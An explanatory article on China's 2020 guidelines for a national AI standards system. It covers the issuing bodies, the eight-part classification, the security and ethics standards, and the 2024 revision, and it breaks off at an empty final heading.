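# China's 2020 Guidelines for a National AI Standards System

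## What the guidelines are and where they came from

The *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* are a Chinese government plan for the technical standards that China should write for artificial intelligence (AI). The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) and four other central bodies issued them in the summer of 2020. The guidelines sort AI standards into eight parts, from terminology to security and ethics, describe what the standards in each part should cover, and set targets for 2021 and 2023. Chinese officials call such a scheme a standards system (标准体系), meaning a planned classification of all the standards a field should have, showing how they relate to one another.

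The 2020 guidelines concern the work of the people who propose, draft and approve standards. They are neither a standard nor a regulation. They contain no technical requirements that a product could be tested against, so a company cannot comply with or breach them.

### Kinds of standard and the bodies behind them

The five issuing bodies meant the guidelines to steer Chinese standards at the national, industry and group levels. National standards come in three forms, which differ in how binding they are.

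| Kind | Code | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, mandatory | GB | The state, at national level | Compulsory |
| National, voluntary | GB/T | The state, at national level | Voluntary, unless a law, regulation or contract refers to it |
| National, guidance document | GB/Z | The state, at national level | Technical advice only |
| Industry | Varies by sector | A ministry, for its sector | Generally voluntary |
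| Group | T/ | An association, for its members and the market | Voluntary |

When the guidelines appeared, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) was trying to shift the balance between these kinds of standards. Its work plan for the year, *2020年全国标准化工作要点* (2020), called for folding the remaining mandatory industry and local standards into mandatory national ones. It also called for strictly limiting the number of voluntary national standards, keeping them mainly for basic subjects and for supporting the mandatory ones. Associations were to supply more of the standards for ordinary products and new technologies, as they had already begun to do in AI. The China Electronics Standardization Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) lists a 2018 group standard for evaluating deep-learning algorithms and several more group standards from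 2019.

Five organisations recur in this history. SAC, part of the ministry-level State Administration for Market Regulation, approves national standards and the committees that draft them. TC28 is the national committee for information technology standards, the Chinese counterpart of the international committee ISO/IEC JTC 1, and it gained an AI subcommittee in spring 2020. TC260 is the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019) had already proposed its own framework for AI security. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the secretariat of TC28's AI subcommittee. The National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group, which SAC created in 2018, coordinates AI standards across the committees.

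### From the 2017 plan to the 2020 guidelines

The political mandate came from the State Council, China's cabinet. Its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*) set the goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research, industry and public services, but the State Council also listed the country's standards system among the things that urgently needed improvement, and it wanted an initial set of AI technical standards by 2020.

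Near its end, the plan called for China to study a framework for AI standards and gradually build standards for basic common matters, interconnection, industry applications, cybersecurity and privacy, guided by the principles of security, usability, interoperability and traceability. The State Council asked trade associations and alliances to speed up work on standards for driverless vehicles and service robots. It also encouraged companies to join or lead the writing of international standards, so that Chinese technical standards "going out" would help bring Chinese products to foreign markets. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) counts 24 uses of the word "standards" in the plan and 26 of "policy". The 2020 guidelines also have headings for basic common matters, industry applications, and security with privacy.

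In January 2018 China announced the General Group and an expert advisory group, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) published a white paper that expanded the cabinet's paragraph into a detailed scheme. CESI (2018) argued that existing standards were too scattered to support the whole field, and that because no country yet had a complete system, China was starting roughly level with everyone else and should move fast. According to Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization* (2018), the white paper was 98 pages long and had contributions from some 30 institutes, universities and companies. The contributors included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic.

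CESI's framework had five layers: foundations, platforms and support, key technologies, products and services, and applications. Security and ethics applied to all five. An appendix listed 200 related standards that were published, in development or proposed, and CESI marked 23 standards as urgent. The 2020 guidelines keep this outline but divide both platforms and support and key technologies into two parts, which turns six headings, counting security and ethics, into eight.

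The white paper lacked official standing. SAC had only guided the work, though Ding and colleagues described it as the issuer, and CESI presented the text as an "initial link" between technology, industry and standardisation that it would keep revising. SESEC (2020), the European standards office in China, judged that a report from a professional institute could serve only as a general reference for people developing AI standards. It thought the new guidelines overcame this weakness because five central regulators backed them, and that their framework significantly refined the old one.

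The point about standing is persuasive, because CESI wrote to share research with people in the industry, while the five bodies wrote to tell public authorities to act. Authorship changed much less. According to the law firm Covington, CESI followed up the white paper by setting up three working groups, one to produce guidelines for the AI standardisation system and two to work on open source and social ethics. CESI had proposed the framework in 2018, and according to its 2021 white paper it also led the preparation of the official standards system, with the General Group bringing in companies, universities, research institutes and users.

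By March 2020, item 55 of SAC's work plan called for standards systems and accompanying guidelines in several fields, including blockchain, the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and new-generation AI. Similar guidelines already existed for smart manufacturing, robots and connected vehicles. CESI reviewed them while preparing the AI standards system and, where the subjects overlapped, referred to the existing text to avoid contradictions.

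### Issuers, dates and addressees

Huanqiu's news page *五部门印发《国家新一代人工智能标准体系建设指南》* (2020) reprints the issuing notice, dated 27 July 2020 and numbered 35 of 2020 in SAC's joint document series. The five bodies issued the guidelines on 4 August, and the central government's website published the text on 9 August. Secondary accounts that give July or August are describing the same document. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation in November 2021.

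Each issuer brought a different kind of authority:

- SAC, which heads the list, controls the approval of national standards and of the committees that draft them.
- The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission regulates the internet and online data. It shares its staff and offices with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the name under which it usually appears in English.
- The National Development and Reform Commission is the state's economic planner.
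- The Ministry of Science and Technology brought responsibility for research policy, and so a link to the technologies that new standards would describe.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the electronics, telecommunications and software industries, issues industry standards for them, and is CESI's parent.

The list of agencies changed in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which reworked the 2020 guidelines. That ministry is listed first, SAC is last, and the science ministry is absent.

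The five bodies that issued the 2020 notice addressed it to their local counterparts: the market regulators, cyberspace offices, development and reform commissions, science departments and industry authorities of every province, autonomous region and centrally governed municipality, and of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. They also sent it to the "relevant" (有关) national technical committees, without naming them. TC28 and TC260 are the obvious candidates, but there were probably others, since CESI's 2021 survey of AI work in China also covers the committees for industrial automation and robots, for audio and video, and for intelligent transport. The notice was not addressed to any companies.

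### The stated principles

The guidelines list eight principles in a single sentence: overall planning, categorised policies, market-driven work, urgent needs first, cross-industry integration, coordinated advancement, independent innovation, and open cooperation. The issuers did not rank them, and several are in tension with one another.

Overall planning requires the system to cover the whole field, including subjects as far from the 2020 market as quantum computing for AI. Putting urgent needs first means leaving much of the system without standards for years. CESI acknowledged this difficulty in 2021, when it wrote that demand for AI standards was uncertain and might change rapidly. It offered the system as a basis for projects over the next two years and said it would need regular updating. SAC also wanted to restrict voluntary national standards, so a system this broad would need industry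 and group standards as well.

The 2020 guidelines mention both market-driven work and "government guidance" in the same sentence. The State Council had suggested in 2017 that companies play the main part in choosing technical routes and setting product standards, while the state handles planning, security, market supervision and ethical rules. The guidelines repeat this idea for industry applications, where the Chinese text makes the market the main driver, with guidance from industry and support from government. But they also specify in advance which industries should go first. They contain no rule for how a committee should choose between a proposal that companies want and one that fits the official list.

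The guidelines' sharpest tension is between independent innovation and open cooperation. Independent innovation (自主创新) is an established Chinese policy term for technology that the country develops and controls itself. The guidelines take domestic demand as the foundation "while also considering the international picture", and they call for closer international exchange and consistency between Chinese and international standards. These aims are compatible as long as Chinese proposals become international standards, but they conflict when an international standard relies on foreign technology and a Chinese alternative exists. Ding and colleagues explain that the choice has financial consequences because a standard can include patented technology, which lets the patent holders collect royalties from other manufacturers. They also warn that an assertive approach to standard-setting could lock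 in particular technologies and stifle competition.

Foreign companies did take part in the preparatory work. IBM's Chinese arm contributed to CESI's 2018 and 2021 white papers, and Microsoft's Chinese arm contributed to the 2021 paper. This is evidence that they had access to the discussion, but not that they influenced which standards SAC later approved.

### What force the document has

The guidelines direct the bodies that propose and approve standards. The notice ends by instructing its addressees to implement the guidelines conscientiously (请认真贯彻执行), which in Chinese administrative practice is an order from a higher authority. According to CESI, the system provides a basis for setting up national standards projects, and Chinese standards organisations follow it in their AI work. Proposers can therefore cite the guidelines in support of a standard that fits a heading in the classification.

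The guidelines' instructions are loose even for these bodies. They assign no standard to any particular committee and set no penalty for delay. SESEC pointed out that they also don't list which standards have been issued, are under research or are planned. A reader can check whether the system as a whole met its targets, but not whether a particular committee failed to do something it was assigned.

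The guidelines created no duties for AI developers when they appeared in August 2020. They affect developers only after a committee or association drafts a standard under one of the headings and the responsible body approves it. Companies must follow the standard if it is a mandatory national one, but they may ignore a voluntary standard until a law, a regulator, a certification scheme or a customer's contract refers to it. CESI described its standards system as "only for guiding and supporting industrial development purposes".

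Voluntary standards can still have considerable force in China. Ding and colleagues observed that standards written for domestic policy act much like regulation even when they are not formally binding, because they add detail to higher-level laws and set out requirements that companies can be audited against. SAC's plans for 2020 support this reading, since the agency wanted standards to be used in quality spot checks, enforcement inspections and credit supervision. The guidelines describe the security and ethics part as a way to establish "a compliance system for AI". However, all of this applies only to finished standards, because a heading in a plan contains no requirements for an inspector to check.

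The five bodies issued the guidelines in a numbered and dated notice, and SESEC described them as "currently in force" in early 2024, when a draft of the revised edition was out for comment. AGORA's *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide* (2020), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, incorrectly lists them as proposed and not yet enacted. An administrative plan of this kind does not need a legislature to enact it. The entry correctly states that the guidelines apply mainly to government, not to the private sector.

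## The eight parts of the standards system

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) and its four co-issuers gave each part of the 2020 system a letter from A to H. A second letter marks a subject within the part, and a third letter divides a few subjects further. Computer vision, for example, has the code EC because it is the third subject in part E, on technologies for particular fields. ECA covers image sensors, chips and networks, ECB covers data and models, and ECC covers image recognition and processing. The codes are unrelated to the prefixes on finished standards, where GB marks a mandatory national standard. In this scheme, GB means smart agriculture.

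A table at the end of the guidelines lists the codes with a short description of each. Its title calls them "directions" for developing standards (标准研制方向). Each row is therefore a subject that somebody should write standards on, and there may eventually be dozens of standards on it or none.

The last row is number 63, so SESEC counted 63 kinds of AI standards. But in CSET's English translation, rows 31, 32 and 33 are all one entry, EE, for virtual and augmented reality, which leaves 61 distinct codes at the lowest level. The main text names three priorities for virtual and augmented reality (producing content, understanding 3D environments and understanding 3D interaction), so the three row numbers may be left over from a division into parts that never got separate codes.

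| Part | Subjects | Lowest-level codes in the English table |
|---|---|---|
| A. Basic general-purpose | Terminology, reference architecture, testing and evaluation | 3 |
| B. Supporting technology and products | Big data, Internet of Things, cloud and edge computing, sensors, storage and transmission | 6 |
| C. Basic software and hardware platforms | Chips, system software, development frameworks | 3 |
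| D. Key general technologies | Machine learning, knowledge graphs, brain-inspired computing, quantum computing, pattern recognition | 5 |
| E. Key field technologies | Language, speech, vision, biometrics, virtual and augmented reality, human-computer interaction | 17 |
| F. Products and services | Robots, vehicles, terminals, services | 4 |
| G. Industry applications | 16 industries | 16 |
| H. Security and ethics | Security and privacy protection, ethics | 7 |

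### From basic terms to finished products

Part A contains the standards that all the other parts rely on. Terminology standards (AA) define terms. A reference architecture describes how AI technologies, applications and value chains relate to one another, so that drafters can see where a new standard would fit. Testing standards cover methods that apply across the field, such as grading the maturity of a company's AI services. Some of the terminology standards are much older than the guidelines. In its 2021 white paper, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) listed a 2001 vocabulary of basic AI concepts and expert systems, along with 2006 vocabularies for machine learning and neural networks.

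Part B covers technologies that AI relies on but that also exist without it, such as cloud computing, sensors and edge computing, which processes data on or near the device that collects it. The issuers wanted standard interfaces for supplying data to AI programs, and requirements for running lightweight models on edge devices. Several of these fields have their own standards systems, and CESI explained that the AI standards system includes only the portions closely tied to AI. CESI applied this limit loosely, since it filed a 2019 standard on connecting smart hotel platforms under BB, the Internet of Things.

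Part C covers the hardware and software for building and running models. It includes tests of chip performance and power consumption, compilers that translate programs for particular chips, and development frameworks, the software toolkits engineers use to build models. The problems behind this part, as CESI described them in 2021, were that AI chips for different uses had incompatible instruction sets and designs, and that compilers came from many manufacturers with no common way to measure their quality. By then an association had issued three group standards for testing deep-learning chips, one each for cloud, edge and terminal devices.

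Part D covers techniques that can serve almost any application. Its machine learning row covers models, training data and evaluation for every major approach, from supervised to reinforcement learning. Knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of things and the relations between them, have a separate row, as do brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI.

Part E covers technologies for particular kinds of input and interaction, which CSET's translators call "key niche technologies". The entries can be very specific. The speech standards include dialect identification and far-field speech recognition, which picks up a speaker across a room. The human-computer interaction standards include eye tracking and handwriting recognition.

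Part F covers products and services that use these techniques. The issuers asked for standards on hardware interfaces for service robots, path planning for industrial robots, driving decisions in smart vehicles, and image recognition on mobile devices. A recent standard, a guidance document on grading the intelligence of AI terminals, would fit here. The State Administration for Market Regulation approved its first part, a reference framework, on 30 April 2026.

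### Industry applications and the links between parts

The 16 industries in part G are manufacturing, agriculture, transport, healthcare, education, commerce, energy, logistics, finance, homes, government services, cities, public security, environmental protection, courts and gaming. The standards requested for them vary considerably. The issuers "urgently" wanted standards for pest-prediction models in agriculture, while energy still needed basic concepts and definitions. They also wanted a uniform format for trial data in the courts, and gaming standards covering everything from game engines to characters that learn by themselves.

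The industry list in part G does not quite match the guidelines' priorities. The issuers named elder care among ten fields where standards should advance first by 2023, but part G has no row for it. A drafter working on elder care would have to use the categories for healthcare, homes or service robots.

In the guidelines' diagram, A is on the far left and supports the other parts, G is across the top, and H is on the far right. G refines (细化) the standards of the other parts to meet the specific needs of industries, which is clearer in the Chinese text, reprinted by Huanqiu, than in the English. H covers security, privacy and ethics, and applies throughout the other parts.

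A 2020 group standard for testing AI systems that help doctors interpret medical images illustrates these links. CESI filed it under GD, smart healthcare. Such a system relies on terms from AA, chips from CA, learning methods from DA and image recognition from ECC, and it has to protect patient data under HA. In principle, the people drafting the healthcare standard can take general requirements from those classes and add only what medicine needs, such as rules for labelling medical data.

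Work did not follow that order. The imaging standard came out in 2020, while the new national standard for AI terminology was still in development in July 2021. The guidelines don't require the general standards to come first, and their principle of putting urgent needs first suggests that more urgent standards should come before them.

### Placing the first four projects

TC28's AI subcommittee began with four projects, which Zhao (2020) listed in April 2020. They covered AI terminology, a technical framework for knowledge graphs, the representation and compression of neural networks, and how a platform supplies computing resources to AI programs. All four plan numbers begin with 2019, so the projects are older than both the subcommittee and the guidelines. Huanqiu's report of the subcommittee's founding meeting confirms that TC28 was already working on the terminology, platform resources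 and knowledge graph projects.

The placements below compare the descriptions in the 2020 table with appendix 2 of CESI's 2021 white paper.

| Project | Plan number | Closest code in the 2020 table | CESI's placement in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI terminology | 20190851 | AA, terminology | AA |
| Knowledge graph technology framework | 20192137 | DB, knowledge graphs | DB |
| Neural network representation and compression, part 1 | 20192138 | CC, development frameworks | DA, machine learning |
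| Platform computing resources | 20192139 | BC, cloud computing | CD, "other" |

Terminology and knowledge graphs are easy to place, although CESI's appendix misprints the knowledge graph project's plan number, repeating the one for platform resources.

The neural network project is harder to classify. Its first part covers convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, and specifies how to describe such a network and make it smaller. The 2020 table lists neural network "expression and compression" under CC, but CESI filed the project under DA. Both choices are reasonable because the standard concerns both the model and the software that has to read it.

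The platform project sets requirements for AI computing resources and for scheduling their use. Cloud computing (BC) is the closest match, since its description covers pooling and scheduling resources and defining interfaces to them. CESI instead classified the project under CD, which is not in the 2020 table and covers other platform standards. CESI's 2021 diagram of the system has an "other" class in every part.

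CESI led the preparation of the official system, so these differences are not an outsider's misreading. They suggest that the codes are a rough guide to subject matter and that two people could file the same standard differently. CESI's appendix also used only the first two letters, which avoided the finest distinctions.

### Face recognition and the problem of overlap

Face recognition falls under at least four codes:

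- **ED, biometric recognition**, covers identifying people by their faces, fingerprints, irises, voices, DNA or gait.
- **FC, smart terminals**, names face recognition on mobile devices.
- **GM, public security**, covers the analysis of video images and the integration of biometric recognition into monitoring and warning systems.
- **HA, security and privacy protection**, applies because face data can identify a person.

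The two closest other codes are ECC, for image recognition in general, and EFB, for reading facial expressions, which can be done without identifying the person.

The parts overlap because the scheme sorts standards by several criteria at once. Part E sorts by technology, F by product, G by industry and H by kind of risk. A face recognition system can be classified by all four, so no single code can describe it. A grid of technologies and industries would show this better, but it would have hundreds of cells, most of them empty.

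CESI classified overlapping standards inconsistently in 2021. It listed some speech standards twice, such as the one for voice interaction in cars, which appears under both EB (speech) and GC (transport). But it listed a 2019 standard for face recognition on mobile devices only under ED, although FC describes it just as well. GM had no entries. A group standard for systems that track people on video appears under healthcare, next to one for detecting body temperature, while a similar planned standard appears under computer vision. Counting standards by code would therefore give a misleading picture of how much China has written on surveillance.

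The drafting committees' work also overlaps. TC28 has a separate subcommittee for biometrics, which develops face recognition standards, and TC260 had a project on protecting biometric information. According to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Computer Vision Working Group*, TC28's AI subcommittee formed the computer vision group on 6 August 2020, two days after the guidelines came out, and the group's work includes vision systems for security and finance. Zhao had expected that TC28 might redivide the work once the AI subcommittee existed. The classification could not settle how to divide it, because it assigns subjects to codes but not to committees.

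### Where the detail lies

Only five of the 45 subjects with two-letter codes have further divisions. Four are in part E: speech has five divisions, natural language processing has four, and computer vision and human-computer interaction have three each. The other is security and privacy protection. Machine learning, on which modern speech and vision systems depend, has one row, as does quantum computing for AI.

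The most likely explanation is the state of Chinese industry at the time. CESI wrote in 2021 that China had reached a leading level in image recognition and intelligent speech, and recommended starting with standards in areas where the country had an advantage and the technology was mature. Companies with products on the market need agreed interfaces and tests, and they can supply the experts to write them.

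The guidelines don't list existing and planned standards, but CESI's appendix does, sorting 215 of them into the scheme. It shows that more rows in the 2020 table did not mean more standards. Biometrics has a single row but 32 entries in the appendix, and speech has 14 entries. Natural language processing has four rows but only one entry, a planned specification for speech translation. The fine divisions are better read as a detailed wish list than as a measure of work done.

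Large general-purpose models have no row of their own. The language section divides the field into separate tasks, such as splitting text into words, tagging parts of speech, parsing sentences, answering questions and translating. This made sense when each task usually had its own program, but it fits poorly with a large language model, which can do all of these tasks and many others. A standard for such a model could go under machine learning, text processing, semantic processing or smart services, but none of those would fully cover it.

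### The 2024 edition

In January 2024, the science and technology department of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a draft replacement for two weeks of comment. The ministry issued the final version, dated 5 June 2024, with the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC. The science ministry is not among the issuing bodies, and the text contains no explanation for its absence.

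The four issuers regrouped the system into seven parts:

| Part in 2024 | Main counterpart in 2020 | Principal changes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Basic general-purpose | A | Adds management and sustainability |
| B. Basic support | B and C | Adds computing equipment and compute centres; drops separate classes for cloud and edge computing |
| C. Key technologies | D and E | Adds large models, agents and embodied AI; drops quantum and brain-inspired computing |
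| D. Products and services | F | Adds digital humans, meaning computer-generated characters that speak and move |
| E. Empowering new-style industrialisation | Manufacturing, in G | Expands one row into eight classes |
| F. Industry applications | The rest of G | Shortens the list of industries |
| G. Safety and governance | H | Adds a governance class that takes in ethics |

Large models now have their own code, CC, which covers standards for training, running and deploying them and for evaluating their output. The new class for intelligent agents, CI, covers systems that use large models to break a job into steps and carry it out, alone or with other agents. Embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a robot or other body, has the code CL.

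The new part E reflects the industry ministry's leading role. It covers "new-style industrialisation", a Chinese policy term for upgrading industry with advanced technology, and includes every stage of manufacturing from research and design through production to marketing and management. It also has classes for the raw materials, consumer goods and equipment industries. The other industries share a single sentence, whereas each had a paragraph in 2020. Commerce, homes, government services, public security, courts and gaming are no longer listed, though the wording leaves room for industries it does not name. Scientific computing and culture and tourism are new, but culture and tourism has no code in the diagram.

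The later edition also drops the third letters and the closing table of directions. This makes the scheme easier to revise, but drafters can learn less from it about what the issuers want. Some categories still overlap. Large language models fall under natural language processing and speech as well as under CC, and face recognition still fits both biometrics and mobile devices. Several codes have also changed meaning. CC meant development frameworks in 2020, and GB has changed from agriculture to governance, so readers need to know the year of the edition to interpret a code.

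The targets are more concrete than in 2020, when the issuers set a number only for preparatory studies, not for finished standards. By 2026, China was to write more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI, have over 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and help write at least 20 international ones. The target of 50 excludes group standards, which associations can produce faster.

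The 2024 text does not formally repeal the 2020 guidelines or mention them. Its preamble presents it as implementing two other documents, the National Standardization Development Outline and the Global AI Governance Initiative. Chinese agencies can also announce a repeal in a separate notice, so the text alone does not settle the older document's legal status. The practical position is clearer for new work, because SAC and the industry ministry now have a more recent plan covering the same field, and only that plan has a place for standards on large models.

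## The security and ethics standards

Part H is meant to provide a compliance system for all the other parts. It has six codes for security and privacy protection, HAA to HAF, and one for ethics, HB. The Standardization Administration of China and its co-issuers didn't explain how the compliance system would work, but the six security areas suggest a possible design. Basic standards would define terms and minimum requirements, other standards would apply them to models, systems and organisations, and testing standards would specify what an inspector measures.

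The six areas come from TC260, the information security committee, whose *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* proposed them in the same order nine months before the guidelines. Part H mostly lists subjects, so the white paper is the best guide to the risks behind them.

### The six security areas

Basic security (HAA) covers terminology, a reference architecture and basic requirements. In 2019 TC260 found that few existing Chinese standards covered the basics of AI security. The others dealt with applications such as biometrics and self-driving cars, or with supporting fields such as big data. Without common basics, each committee might define a secure AI system differently.

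Standards for data, algorithms and models (HAB) would set rules for managing anonymised user data, keeping data secure while people label it, and making models dependable. TC260 was concerned about several new kinds of attack, in which someone alters an input so that a model misreads it (an adversarial example), plants bad examples in the training data (data poisoning), or copies a model without permission (model theft). Carelessness was also a danger. In February 2019 the company SenseNets exposed face recognition data on more than 2.5 million people, mainly because it had not protected a database with a password.

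Technology and system security (HAC) covers open-source frameworks, secure engineering and computing facilities. Many AI companies build on the same free software, so one flaw can affect many products. According to TC260, Chinese cybersecurity companies had repeatedly found vulnerabilities in software related to machine learning, including the TensorFlow and Caffe frameworks.

Management and service standards (HAD) apply to organisations. They would set requirements for risk management, supply chains, security operations and the abilities of security service providers. An AI company may rely on outside firms to collect data, label it and train the model, and some of those firms protect data better than others.

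Testing and evaluation standards (HAE) would provide methods and indicators for assessing models, systems, service platforms, data security and application risks. They are needed to check whether a product meets the other requirements. TC260 acknowledged that testing has limits. A system in a complex environment can face more situations than anyone can test, and one that keeps learning after release may behave unpredictably.

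Product and application standards (HAF) would adapt the requirements to particular uses. The issuers suggested standards for smart door locks, smart speakers, automated risk control and automated customer service. They sought products that were mature, widely used or in urgent need of security. A smart speaker might qualify because, as TC260 described, an attacker could take it apart, put a back door in its memory chip, and then take control of it or steal personal data.

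### Two translation points

The English text of part H is narrower than the Chinese in two places. The word 安全 means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm).

CSET's translators rendered 安全 as "security" throughout part H. In translating the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2024 edition, they alternated between "safety", "security" and both together. The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) has 安全 twice in its Chinese title, which CSET translated once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". A reader who compares only the English versions could conclude that China added safety to its standards system in 2024, although the Chinese word had not changed.

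Part H focuses mainly on security in the narrow sense. TC260 defined AI security in 2019 as part of cybersecurity, and most of the six areas concern attacks, leaks and weak software. But TC260 also included accidents in its definition and discussed the danger to people from faulty medical devices and self-driving cars, so part H's scope includes accidental harm.

The other word is 可信赖, which appears in the Chinese text of HAB that Huanqiu reprinted. It is closer to "trustworthiness", but CSET's translation calls for the "reliability" of models. Chinese has a separate word for reliability, 可靠性. TC260's later white paper on AI security, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (Yao, Shangguan and colleagues, 2023), uses 可靠性 for a system that keeps working as intended under bad conditions, and 可信赖性 to translate the title of an international report on AI trustworthiness.

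Yao and colleagues explained that international standards on trustworthiness also cover transparency, explainability, robustness and controllability. A committee working from the Chinese text could therefore write standards on whether people can understand and control a model, as well as whether it works consistently. The guidelines do not define 可信赖, so they allow this broader reading without requiring it.

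### The ethics entry and the omissions

The guidelines place all ethics standards under one category, coded HB. These standards would set requirements for AI services that clash with traditional morality and the legal order. CSET translated the Chinese verb 冲击 as "impact", but the verb suggests a blow or a shock. The research priorities are medicine, transport and emergency rescue, although the document's list of key points includes only medicine and emergency response.

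In 2019, TC260 had noted that the law may not settle whether the designer or the user is responsible when an AI system misdiagnoses a patient or a self-driving car causes a crash. It also asked whether AI should have some legal rights. The guidelines give no reason for including emergency rescue, but a likely one is that rescuers have to decide quickly whom to help first.

The ethics entry describes a problem but names no values. Part H does not mention fairness, transparency or human control, although TC260 had listed fairness, transparency and controllability among the attributes of secure AI. A committee could still address these values under ethics or trustworthiness.

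Part H also does not mention risks from highly capable general-purpose systems, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or operators losing control of a model. It sets no levels of computing power or ability above which stricter requirements would apply. A plan for future standards would not normally contain such thresholds, but the issuers did not ask any committee to develop them either. Their closest request is for evaluation indicators under HAE, in which a committee could choose to include a threshold.

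### How TC260 and the AI subcommittee divided the work

According to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), the committees came to share the work on part H. TC28's AI subcommittee works on trustworthiness and management, and TC260 works on the security of generative AI and the identification of AI-generated content.

General standards on AI security were slow to appear. In May 2023, almost three years after the guidelines, Yao and colleagues listed only four Chinese ones, and none was a published national standard. TC260 was drafting two, one on assessing the security of machine learning algorithms and one on a security framework for AI computing platforms. The AI subcommittee had a project for a third, on AI management systems. The fourth, a group standard on risk management capability from an electronics industry association, was the only one published.

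Standards for particular applications were much further along. The white paper also lists 14 published national standards on security matters directly related to AI. Thirteen cover biometrics, such as face, voice and gait recognition, and one covers data from cars. TC260 was responsible for eight of the 14 and TC28's biometrics subcommittee for six. None is specifically about door locks or speakers, the first two products the issuers had named.

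#### TC260 and generative AI

By 2023, generative AI had changed TC260's priorities. Yao and colleagues described six risks, including models too complex to explain and leaks of private information when companies train models on what users type. They also warned that models containing values contrary to China's social consensus could threaten its "online ideological security" (网络意识形态安全), which part H does not cover. They called for standards for training data and the work of human labellers, extending the 2020 request for secure data labelling.

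TC260 published a technical document on generative AI in February 2024 that, according to CSET, became the basis for a national standard. That standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and is voluntary, as the GB/T prefix indicates. The authorities also finalised the training data standard in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft that November.

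By then TC260 was planning its own standards system. It had published a general framework, which AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) summarises as a people-centred approach to preventing AI risks. According to SESEC, TC260 released a draft AI security standards system for comment in January 2025. The draft sorts standards by the risks they reduce. Three kinds of risk are inherent in AI (in models and algorithms, in data, and in systems), and four kinds come from its use. This makes the purpose of each standard easier to see than in part H, where a reader often has to infer the risk from the subject.

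TC260 set up a working group for AI security in spring 2026, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) counts 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. At its first meeting the group discussed two proposed mandatory standards:

- One covers AI services that interact with people in a human-like way. Participants debated over-reliance on AI, the deletion of a system's memories and the protection of children. The group's leaders expected approval in April 2027.
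- The other covers AI agents. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and a means of emergency shutdown.

The agent proposal comes closer to the problem of losing control of an AI system than anything in part H. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature and binding rules were premature. While work on the proposal continued, TC260 issued a practice guideline on 1 July for deploying and using agents securely, as USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports.

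#### The trustworthiness group

The AI subcommittee's trustworthiness group produced GB/T 46347-2025, a national standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks. It came out in October 2025, three years after the group standard on the same subject. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) explains that the drafters followed the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 in describing the risk management process, but devised their own assessment model, with graded risk levels, elements of risk and requirements for an organisation's capabilities. They also included a quantitative method for determining a product's risk level. Developers, users and outside assessors can apply the standard, which is voluntary, as is GB/T 45654-2025.

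In December 2025 the group discussed a proposal for a national standard on managing the risks of generative AI. China is also leading work on an international document on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 25568. The proposal's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, contribute to both. They planned to borrow the international document's framework but replace much of its technical content, because they thought its specifications would be hard to apply directly in China. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international text was final.

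This proposal shows that the two committees have divided their work loosely. According to CESI, generative AI security belongs to TC260, yet the trustworthiness group wants to write a standard on generative AI risks. CESI's list of standards for large models also includes a planned guidance document on evaluating the alignment of large language models, meaning how well their behaviour fits human intentions and values. For the same system, TC260 can set security requirements for the service while the AI subcommittee assesses the model or the organisation behind it, but developers may still have to follow overlapping documents from both.

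### Safety and governance in the 2024 edition

The 2024 edition turned part H into part G and kept the six security areas almost unchanged, but rewrote the ethics entry.

| Subject | Part H, 2020 | Part G, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Six areas | The same areas, plus safety labelling and content identifiers |
| Ethics | One entry on conflicts with morality and law | Ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethics review |
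| Qualities of AI systems | Trustworthiness of models | Robustness, reliability and traceability |
| Privacy | Part of the security heading | No mention |
| Priority fields for ethics | Medicine, transport and emergency rescue | None |
| Example products | Locks, speakers, risk control and customer service | None |

The new governance class is more useful to drafters because its standards are meant to set out technical requirements and evaluation methods. It is much easier for a committee to write a test for whether a system treats groups of people differently than for whether it conflicts with traditional morality. Content identifiers, which mark material as AI-generated, also address a problem that had become more pressing since 2020.

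The removal of privacy from the text probably matters little, because data security remains and China had by then adopted a Personal Information Protection Law. More significantly, part G, like part H, mentions no risk from highly capable general systems and sets no thresholds. The issuers added large models and agents to the technology section of the standards system without calling for safety standards specific to them.

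### Ethics documents up to 2026

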